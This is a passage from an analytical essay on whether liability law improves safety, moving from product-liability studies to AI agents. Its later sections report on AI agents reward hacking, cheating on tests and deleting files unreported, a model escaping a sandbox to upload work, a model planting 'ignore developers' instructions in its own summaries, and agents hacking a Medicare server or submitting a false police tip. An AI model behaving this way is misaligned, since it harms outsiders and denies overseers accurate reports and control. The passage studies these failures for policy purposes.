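Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a handful of crude studies can't justify Polinsky and Shavell's scepticism. They complain that the pair demand statistical proof that liability works but accept anecdotes about markets. Markets can also react too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.

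They also doubt that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits. A lawsuit can uncover a danger that reporters then publicise and regulators investigate. If victims could no longer sue, customers and regulators might learn less.

Their best objection is that the studies tested only whether stricter liability for defective products improved on negligence law, which already let people sue careless manufacturers before the 1960s. The studies did not test whether products would be as safe if nobody could sue at all.

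In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell reply that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They also argue that if the threat of negligence claims had made manufacturers more careful, a stricter rule should have made them even more careful, and the researchers should have seen accidents fall.

That doesn't follow if manufacturers had already taken the cheapest precautions. In the clothing shop's example, the first $2,000 of care prevents 50 wrong promises a year, while the third $2,000 prevents only eight. A researcher who measured only the third $2,000 could easily conclude that care hardly matters. Deployers of AI agents are probably much closer to the first $2,000, since most misled customers never make a claim. The early product studies therefore apply less to deployers than to a manufacturer that was already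 paying for much of the harm it caused.

Polinsky and Shavell make a stronger point when they note that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study in which product liability reduced accidents. The closest evidence is a set of interviews from 1983, in which George Eads and Peter Reuter asked executives at large firms how they designed products. Liability influenced the executives more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave them no clear idea of what to change. Polinsky and Shavell put little weight on such surveys, because executives' accounts don't measure accidents and two business surveys in consecutive years produced very different answers.

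The two sides also disagree about whether planes and vaccines are typical products. Goldberg and Zipursky think a plane manufacturer would work hard to prevent crashes even if nobody could sue, and that biology and regulation leave vaccine manufacturers few ways to change their products. Polinsky and Shavell reply that manufacturers can still add backup parts to a plane's landing gear or use an inactivated virus in a vaccine. Deployers can often change an AI agent within days, as the clinic in Hamm did, so they should be able to respond to liability faster than manufacturers of planes or vaccines.

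### How liability may have made flying more dangerous

In *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (2008), Nelson and Drews argue that liability made small planes less safe by making new ones too expensive. The 775% rise in manufacturers' liability costs between 1976 and 1986 reduced sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying their old ones, so the average plane got older. Nelson and Drews estimate that this ageing raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some pilots to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents and deaths.

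The estimate could be right about old planes and still overstate the effect of liability, because the recession of the early 1980s or expensive fuel may have caused part of the fall in sales. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could apply to AI. If liability made a well-supervised commercial agent expensive, a small firm might keep an outdated one or assemble its own from an open-weight model. Assembling its own would be a bit like buying a homebuilt plane, because the firm would lose whatever monitoring the model provider offers.

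In 1994, partly in response to the industry's decline, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act. It barred most claims against the manufacturer of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was 18 years old. About two-thirds of small planes were already that old, so their owners immediately lost the right to bring most such claims.

Helland and Tabarrok saw that the 18-year cutoff on manufacturers' liability separated its effect on manufacturers from its effect on owners and pilots. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if planes have fewer accidents after the cutoff, owners and pilots must be behaving differently.

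They used the federal aircraft register and accident records from 1982 to 2003 to compare planes over 18 with younger planes, before and after the law. They allowed for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. In the 2008 draft, losing the right to sue reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%. The reduction was almost the same when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law passed. The effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, which suggests that it wasn't caused by something else that happens to planes at 18. The published estimate is a 13.6% reduction, according to Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

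Owners retired some of their old planes and flew the rest much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal. Helland and Tabarrok had to use accident reports, which record details such as seat belt use and inspections, to find out whether owners and pilots also took more precautions. Careful pilots have fewer accidents, so planes in accident reports aren't typical. The researchers therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should happen to careful and careless pilots at more similar rates. After the law, owners who could no longer sue were more likely to have had their planes inspected in the past year, and their pilots were more likely to have filed a flight plan and worn a seat belt.

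The 13.6% figure may overstate the safety gain. In the draft, nearly all of the reduction was in minor accidents, and serious accidents showed no detectable fall. Helland and Tabarrok thought their estimate for minor accidents, a fall of almost 100%, was too large. They calculated that an 11% reduction would mean about 58 fewer deaths a year, but that assumes deaths fell in proportion to accidents, which seems unlikely if serious accidents didn't fall.

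The study doesn't show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because those designs were already fixed. This limits its relevance to AI, where a model provider can update its model and a shop can change its agent's instructions overnight. A law that protected them from claims over older systems would remove a reason to fix those systems. Pilots also have much more control over accidents than most users of a company's chatbot have over its mistakes. The owner of a personal shopping agent is more like a pilot, and if she expects a full refund for every mistake, she may not bother to set a spending limit.

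### Research spending and the fear of lawsuits

Viscusi and Michael Moore found that where liability costs were low compared with sales, higher costs were associated with more spending on research and development. The effect weakened as liability costs rose, and where they were very high, further increases were associated with less research. One explanation is that a moderate threat of lawsuits encourages firms to develop safer products, but a severe threat encourages them to leave the market.

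Viscusi warns that cause and effect are hard to separate here, because industries that develop a lot of new technology may attract more lawsuits as a result. Research spending is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a firm might spend it on making its product faster or cheaper. If the pattern is real, most deployers of chatbots have little to fear from higher liability. An airline that pays C$20,300 a year in claims is far below the level at which it would stop developing better chatbots.

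Viscusi is more worried about how juries treat companies that measure risk. Chrysler had calculated that it wasn't worthwhile to redesign a minivan's door latch, which would have cost $100,000 plus 50 cents a vehicle. Jurors awarded $250 million in punitive damages. In an experiment, mock jurors punished a company for a similar analysis even though it had used the government's own procedures and value for a life. A firm that tests its agent, finds that one answer in 200 is wrong and decides to accept this could look just as callous in court. It may prefer not to measure the error rate, like the companies whose lawyers discouraged written reports after cyberattacks.

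Punitive damages don't seem to make firms more careful. Viscusi compared rates of chemical accidents, medical accidents, accidental deaths and other risks in American states that allow punitive damages and states that don't, and found no significant difference.

### Fewer accidental deaths or less careful hospitals?

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated that limiting liability saved about 24,000 lives in the United States between 1981 and 2000, according to Viscusi. During that period, many states made it harder to win large awards, for example by reforming product liability or capping damages for pain and suffering. Rubin and Shepherd compared accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, in states that passed such laws and states that didn't. They think liability causes deaths by raising the price of products and services that keep people safe. If a smoke alarm costs more because its manufacturer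 expects lawsuits, fewer people will buy one.

The idea is reasonable, but the estimate needs more support. It includes many deaths that no manufacturer could have prevented, a weakness it shares with Priest's study. States that limited liability may also have differed from other states in ways that affected accidents. A direct test of the explanation would check whether prices fell after the reforms, whether people bought more safety products, and whether the deaths those products prevent then became rarer.

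Research on hospitals, by contrast, suggests that liability improves safety. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared five states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005 with states that didn't. They found more preventable harm to hospital patients after the caps. The five states were Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Relias Media, a trade publisher for hospital managers, reported that injuries rose after the caps but deaths did not.

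This is better evidence about care than a count of all accidental deaths, because it covers harm that hospitals can prevent and that patients can sue over. It also fits the economic theory. Patients can rarely judge in advance how careful a hospital is, so hospitals may lose little business when they become less careful. Customers dealing with a company's AI agent are in much the same position.

For car accidents, where the question is whether liability makes drivers more careful, Jotwell describes the results of nearly a dozen studies as mixed.

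### Medical devices and their suppliers

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, matching large groups of lawsuits with applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new devices. While a company faced such lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce another device of that type. The litigation lasted seven years on average. Competitors that made the same type of device also applied less often, though the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the cases ended, and the slowdown didn't spread to other types of device.

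Devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, in that reports of problems with them were less likely to involve a death or injury. Companies also filed more safety-related patents. The lawsuits may not have caused these changes, since devices might have improved anyway, and a company that expects trouble may launch only its safest designs. But the older studies of planes, cars and vaccines did not find this kind of improvement.

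The delay matters because doctors and patients have to keep using older devices in the meantime. Lawyers may cause part of the delay by advising caution, because if a company redesigns its product during a lawsuit, the other side may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. Deployers of AI agents have the same problem, since the judges in Hamm counted the clinic's fix against it.

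From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept some reports of problems with about 100 types of device in a database that it never disclosed. Galasso and Luo found that whether the public could see the reports strongly affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. A public register of AI agent failures might therefore increase the pressure on firms without any change in liability law.

Their earlier work shows how lawsuits against a supplier can reduce innovation. In 1990, Vitek, the leading manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Fearing similar lawsuits, other suppliers of plastics and silicone began to withdraw from the whole implant market, which brought them only a small part of their revenue. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for implants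 fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. That figure excludes jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits, so the fall was in devices such as heart valves and artificial joints. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patents gradually recovered over the next four or five years.

Patents do not measure injuries, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have been dangerous. But Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because the harm is hard to predict and many of the firms that build on a large supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt. A model provider that earned little from, say, small medical start-ups might stop serving them if it had to pay for their mistakes. The comparison is limited because DuPont sold a general-purpose material and did not help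 design the implants, whereas a model provider can often reduce hallucinations in every product built on its model.

### Where liability should help most

Polinsky and Shavell's arguments suggest that liability adds most to safety when customers can't see the risk, when the victims aren't customers, when regulation is weak, and when a dangerous product does little damage to the firm's reputation.

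Hidden risks are common with AI agents. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a lawnmower shield that stops the blades from throwing stones. Buyers who don't understand the danger won't pay for the shield, but a manufacturer that expects lawsuits might add it anyway. The clothing shop's customers also don't know how often its agent is wrong. But a customer may never find out that the agent was wrong to refuse her a refund, while someone hit by a stone knows she has been hurt. Liability works best when buyers can't see the risk beforehand but victims can recognize the harm afterwards, which is true of only some of an agent's mistakes.

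Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms outsiders, such as fishermen after an oil spill, who lack a customer's leverage. This hardly applies to a returns agent, which deals almost entirely with the shop's own customers. It does apply to the Munich publisher that Google's AI Overview defamed, and to the person who allegedly lost a place in a fitness class to someone else's agent. It should apply more often as firms and consumers use agents more on other people's websites. But IMDA's working group found that outsiders may also have the most trouble winning a negligence claim.

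Regulation of most business agents is weaker than that of planes or medicines. A plane manufacturer needs government approval for its design, and federal investigators look into every civil aircraft accident. The shop's returns agent needs no such approval, and consumer regulators have seldom acted against failures like its false promise. Liability can therefore improve a returns agent more than an agent inside a medical device, which regulators may already have examined.

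Reputational pressure varies most. Reporters watch the big model providers much as they watched Tylenol, and Cursor apologised within days when customers began to cancel. Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to be weaker when a product has few buyers, or when losses are small, rare or hard to trace. Those conditions fit a small shop whose agent occasionally costs someone $200.

Legal costs matter less for such a shop than for a car manufacturer if customers can use a cheap tribunal. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, paid about 19 cents in tribunal fees for each dollar of damages. That excludes both sides' time and the tribunal's cost to the public, but the total is probably still far below the dollar or more spent per dollar of damages in the average American product case. For small claims against deployers, liability could be worthwhile even if it prevented only a modest number of errors.

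## Whether punishing visible errors reduces hidden misalignment

A customer who loses $200 on a coat knows that something went wrong, but other faults have no effect she could notice. Suppose the shop scores its returns agent with an automatic checker, and the agent has learned to satisfy the checker instead of applying the returns policy. As long as the checker is accurate, customers get the right answers and nobody has a claim. But the agent is still misaligned, and it will give a wrong answer whenever the checker would accept one.

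Claims and fines can reduce hidden misalignment only indirectly, if the work a firm does to prevent visible errors also happens to remove it.

### What customers notice

People don't complain about misaligned behaviour that looks correct, and a regulator that tests the agent directly will miss it unless the tester knows what to look for.

Some of this behaviour already costs people money. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study from Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 models booked flights for travellers whose interests conflicted with the platform's. Fifteen favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. Travellers are unlikely to notice that they have overpaid.

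Public complaints give a rough idea of what users notice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% involve overeagerness and 17% involve destructive actions. Only 6% involve reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task so that it passes a check, and 0.4% involve hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the reports. Cheating may be rare, or users may seldom catch it. The published reports come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, where many users are programmers who, unlike the shop's customers, can inspect an agent's work.

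METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a smaller and more selective list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something or avoid detection. The list includes only cases that somebody discovered, so it provides little evidence of how often concealment succeeds.

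### How often current agents cheat

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often different models cheat in its tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the results of 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

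| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to dismiss as noise. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

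Customers would often miss this kind of cheating. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it. The person who asked got the space and had no reason to complain. The other team would find the file missing when it needed it, and might never learn what had happened.

Published rates could still make hidden cheating matter in court. If a shop's agent deletes a stranger's files, the claimant can ask why the shop chose a model that cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs when others almost never did. The shop might answer that Gray Swan didn't test returns agents, or that another model was worse in other ways. Model rankings do depend on the hazard. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an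 attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a good deal. That is encouraging for liability, since a developer under pressure could change its training.

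But AISI also found that simple checks are unreliable. When it asked models about their conduct, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI caught the attempts with an AI monitor that it had revised several times and compared with cases its staff had found by hand. It thinks the monitor still missed some. A small shop that asks its agent whether it followed the rules will learn much less than AISI did.

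### When one kind of safety work crowds out another

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, such as encouraging curiosity, and spend the time on tested skills instead. Both can be right, because rewarding one task also changes how people divide their attention among all their tasks.

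A small version of the argument fits a firm that runs or builds AI agents. The firm puts effort *v* into errors that customers can see and effort *h* into hidden misalignment. Each unit of *v* saves it *b* in claims, fines and lost customers. Each unit of *h* is worth *m*, perhaps because the firm fears a later accident or because its researchers care about the problem. The total cost of the effort is

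(*v*² + *h*²)/2 + *cvh*.

The number *c* lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, doing more of one kind of work makes the other more expensive, as would happen if both needed the same few engineers. If *c* is negative, doing more of one makes the other cheaper, as when a good logging system helps engineers find both kinds of fault.

The firm adds each kind of effort until another unit costs as much as it is worth, which gives *b* = *v* + *ch* and *m* = *h* + *cv*. Solving these for hidden work gives

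*h* = (*m* − *cb*)/(1 − *c*²).

The table shows what happens when *m* is 1 and a court or regulator raises the value of preventing visible errors by half.

| | *b* | Visible work (*v*) | Hidden work (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work competes (*c* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| The work overlaps (*c* = −0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the two kinds of work compete, the larger penalty doubles the visible work and halves the hidden work. If *b* reached 2, the firm would stop working on hidden misalignment. When the two kinds of work overlap, the same penalty increases both. Even a firm that put no value on hidden work would then do some of it. With *m* at 0 and *b* at 1, *h* is 0.67.

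Even with overlap, penalties for visible errors are an indirect way to encourage work on hidden misalignment. Raising *b* by 0.5 adds 0.33 to *h*, while raising *m* by 0.5 adds 0.67. A regulator that could measure this work should therefore reward it directly, but *m* is hard to raise for work that outsiders can't easily evaluate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage if important parts of a job are hard to measure and compete with the rest for the worker's time. The equivalent here would be to penalize visible errors lightly. That seems unwise, because the shop's customers would bear more losses and work on hidden misalignment would increase only at firms that already had another reason to do it.

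Their other suggestions are more useful. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else. A model provider could likewise have a separate team, with its own staff and computing budget, study hidden misalignment. If the teams shared nothing, *c* would be 0 and *h* would equal *m* however large the penalties were. An employer can also restrict what a worker may do when the work is hard to evaluate. A cap on refunds similarly restricts an AI agent, whatever it is trying to achieve.

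The clothing shop can't inspect the model's aims or retrain it, so its *h* is close to 0 and punishing its visible errors can't crowd out much work on hidden misalignment. The sign of *c* matters mostly for model providers, which work on both visible errors and hidden misalignment and usually pay no damages when a customer loses $200.

### Evidence that the work overlaps

The best reason to expect overlap is that a narrow fault and broad misalignment can have the same cause. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

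It also behaved worse outside coding. The researchers asked it open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model rate the answers for harm. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including advice to do illegal things and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for a retrained version of GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

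Models given the same training with secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. Most tellingly, the insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues think the model picks up the intention behind the examples, which seems bad when the assistant secretly gives someone dangerous code but not when the user asked for it.

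Training a model on bad advice can have the same effect as training it on bad code. Betley and colleagues cite other researchers who trained models on poor medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, and found misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Another group produced broad misalignment by training models to cheat. A provider that removes such material from its training data to avoid lawsuits over bad advice may therefore also prevent broader misalignment, in which case *c* is negative.

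The damage also seems at least partly reversible. In one cited study, the broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Later training on a small number of harmless examples notably reduced it, even when those examples came from another field. Neither limiting the share of insecure examples nor retraining on harmless ones sounds expensive.

Penalizing the false promise about the coat is much less likely to reduce hidden misalignment. A model that guesses at a returns policy it doesn't have has made a mistake without any apparent bad intent. The shop will probably fix it by adding the thirty-day rule to the model's instructions, which doesn't change the model's aims. Penalties are more likely to reduce hidden misalignment when the visible error is itself a kind of dishonesty, such as an agent telling a customer it has sent a refund when it hasn't.

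Tests can also miss misalignment that remains after retraining. Some of the retrained models gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would not have revealed the problem. Asking the models to answer in Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in some models that had seemed fine when they answered in ordinary prose. A provider that tests its model only in ordinary conversation could therefore conclude that it had solved the problem, while an agent built on the same model still misbehaved in the more technical setting where it works.

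Cheating can spread between agents without retraining. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

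Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This makes early correction more valuable to a deployer, because one cheat can lead to many. But if a firm responds to a complaint by rejecting one agent's shortcut, other agents may still be able to read it, so the firm should also delete it from the shared record. Liability gives the firm a reason to reject the shortcut, but a customer would never know whether the firm had also deleted it.

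### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A model can behave well because it expects someone to check. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tried to measure how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader wants (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). The grader is whatever scores the model's work, in training, in a test or in use. In an extreme case the researchers describe, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

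Models can be suspicious of what they read in a prompt, so the experiment changed their beliefs through training. It had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote fictional articles and textbook pages saying that graders reward one style of code, while OpenAI's leaders prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse.
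4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the results.

The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. If a model uses the style 80% of the time when it believes the grader likes it, and 30% when it believes the leaders like it and the grader doesn't, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignored the grader's preferences would have a gap of about zero, or a negative gap if it followed the leaders' preferences.

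Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, all before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as the model went through more reinforcement learning, while its preferences among the other authorities stayed close to zero. They also checked the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat, and its average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

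Code style is harmless, so they repeated the experiment to test honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. Early in training, the model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on whether it kept its promise, but late in training they had a large effect. These models had no safety training, so finished models may behave better.

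Liability can strengthen a model's tendency to be honest only when it expects a reward. A provider that fears claims will test for the behaviour that leads to them, and a model that seeks high scores will be honest in those tests. Customers may benefit from seeing fewer errors, but the provider can no longer tell from the scores whether the model is honest or only expects honesty to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about the grader, not its preferences.

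Training against a visible sign of misconduct can also teach an AI model to hide the misconduct. The small model of *v* and *h* leaves this out by assuming that work on visible errors never adds to hidden misalignment. Suppose instead that each unit of *v* undoes *k* units of *h*. When the work overlaps, the larger penalty adds 0.67 to *v* and 0.33 to *h*, so it makes hidden misalignment worse if *k* is more than 0.5. Nobody seems to have estimated *c* or *k* for a real company, so confident claims in either direction are hard to justify.

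The value of *k* probably depends on how the firm prevents the visible errors. Deployers usually add a filter, an approval step or a clearer instruction. These changes don't retrain the model, so they can't teach it to conceal anything, but they also don't improve its aims. Further training by the provider could do much more good, but it carries the risk of teaching concealment.

### Making hidden faults costly

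Another approach is to make more hidden behaviour visible, so that ordinary penalties can apply to it. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o agents did all the buying and selling. Each seller knew the quality of its goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. When ratings were the only restraint, sellers exploited the rating system and misrepresented their goods.

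In another version, a seller could back its claim with a deposit. Buyers learned the true quality after buying and could pay a fixed fee to challenge a false claim. If the challenge succeeded, the buyer received the deposit. Deception fell, and the market also held up better when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure. An earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers had similar results.

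Suppose a seller charges $10 for an item advertised as good. A good one costs $6 to make and a poor one costs $2, so honesty earns $4 and lying earns $8. If the seller must post a $7 deposit, a liar who loses a challenge forfeits it and earns $1. Lying then earns less than honesty, on average, once buyers challenge more than about 57% of the false claims.

The results support liability where the agent is deceiving customers on its owner's behalf. The simulated sellers lied because lying was profitable, and a penalty made honesty more profitable. But these agents were pursuing the profit their owners wanted, and a penalty on the owner might not deter an agent with an aim of its own. The design also relies on buyers learning the truth, which the traveller with the overpriced sponsored flight never does.

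A lawsuit can sometimes expose faults that customers can't see. American courts let claimants demand the other side's internal documents, and Europe's new product liability rules allow courts to order disclosure. A family that sues over a death might obtain test results showing that the company knew about a fault affecting every user. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that reporters and regulators could then use those results.

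This depends on somebody suffering a visible harm serious enough to justify an expensive case. The harm in the coat example isn't, and Moffatt's small claim revealed nothing about how the chatbot worked. Large cases often settle before a trial makes the evidence public, as the one over Sewell Setzer's death did. Even complete records may not explain why an agent acted as it did, since the models in AISI's tests seldom described their own cheating accurately.

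Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for problems, much as the fear of lawsuits led lawyers to discourage written reports after cyberattacks. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a hidden fault. A test that would find the fault costs $20,000, and repairing it costs $300,000. An unrepaired fault has a 10% chance of causing harm that leads to a lawsuit, in which case the provider would pay $1 million if it hadn't known about the fault and $5 million if its own records showed that it had.

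Without the test, the expected cost is 20% of 10% of $1 million, or $20,000. With the test, the provider would repair any fault it found, because leaving it would cost an expected $500,000. The test and the possible repair cost an average of $80,000, so the provider is better off not testing.

A court could change this by treating a provider that didn't test as if it had known about the fault. Skipping the test would then cost an expected $100,000, so the provider would run it. This rule works only if hidden faults are discovered reasonably often. If the chance of a lawsuit were 5% instead of 10%, skipping the test would again be cheaper, at $50,000 against $70,000.

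The court would also have to judge the quality of the test, which may be difficult even for experts. Anthropic acknowledged after serious incidents in 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. In the example with a 10% chance of a lawsuit, suppose another test also costs $20,000 but finds the fault only half the time, and a provider that tests and finds nothing pays $1 million if it is sued. Including repairs and damages, this test costs the provider an average of $60,000, compared with $80,000 for the one that always works, so the provider will choose the less reliable test if the court accepts either.

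## Which of these investments would help against more capable agents

Some of the investments that liability encourages, such as a cap on refunds, could restrain both unreliable and misaligned agents. The table covers each investment, first for the clothing shop and then for a company whose agent can write software, find security flaws and work alone for days.

| Investment | For the clothing shop | For a far more capable agent |
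|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Lead some customers to check an answer | Almost useless, because the people at risk may never see them |
| Approved answers | Stop the agent inventing a returns policy | Little use, because they govern what the agent tells customers and not what it does elsewhere |
| Spending limits | Cap the loss from wrong refunds | Some use, but an agent can do great harm without spending money |
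| Human approval | Catches unusual refunds before payment | Useful for a few drastic actions, weaker when harm builds up over many small steps |
| Access limits | Keep the agent out of systems it doesn't need | Very useful if they withstand an agent that looks for flaws in them |
| Logs | Show why the agent promised a refund | Very useful if someone reads them in time and the agent can't alter them |
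| Power to stop the agent | Ends a run of wrong refunds | Very useful if someone notices the problem in time |

Access limits, logs and the power to stop an agent look most useful against a catastrophe, but a more capable agent is better at defeating them. OpenAI describes a model running in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to block outside connections. The model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability that would let it upload its work to GitHub, found one and uploaded the work. Earlier models had given up, so tests on them would have made the sandbox look secure.

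Human approval works best when an employee can judge each action on its own, as with a $200 refund. OpenAI points out that agents now run for hours, days or weeks, and that checking single actions no longer shows where the work is heading. The employee would struggle to notice that the 300th change to a program, harmless on its own, combines with earlier changes to bypass the company's security.

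An agent may also write some of the records that people use to check on it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model put instructions into its summaries of its own work, including some to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A company therefore needs logs that the agent can't edit.

### Reliable agents get more to do

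Firms trust a reliable agent with more, so better reliability can increase the harm it can do. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly approves one refund in 100 and can pay at most $100. If every error costs the full amount, the shop loses an average of $1 per request. The shop improves the agent until it errs once in 1,000 requests, then raises the limit to $5,000 and stops the employee checks. The shop could now lose an average of up to $5 per request, although the agent is ten times as reliable.

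The shop would see the losses and lower the limit again. A company that gives a reliable agent control of its servers may not be able to correct the mistake. Persistence makes an agent more likely to finish a customer's task, but it is also how OpenAI's model got out of its sandbox.

Better controls limit the damage even when an agent only appeared to be reliable. They can also make companies overconfident, since a company that can stop an agent within seconds may let it do riskier work.

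### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics website of Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and texts released in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. On the Medicare site it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, read some of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

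OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases, in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

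One site belonged to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a page about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

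Anderson also mentions a model that submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before the last step. As with the shop's refund limit, software should have enforced the stop.

Services Australia and the Philadelphia police were outsiders, so a warning under a chat window could not have helped them. They learned what had happened only because the developer told them.

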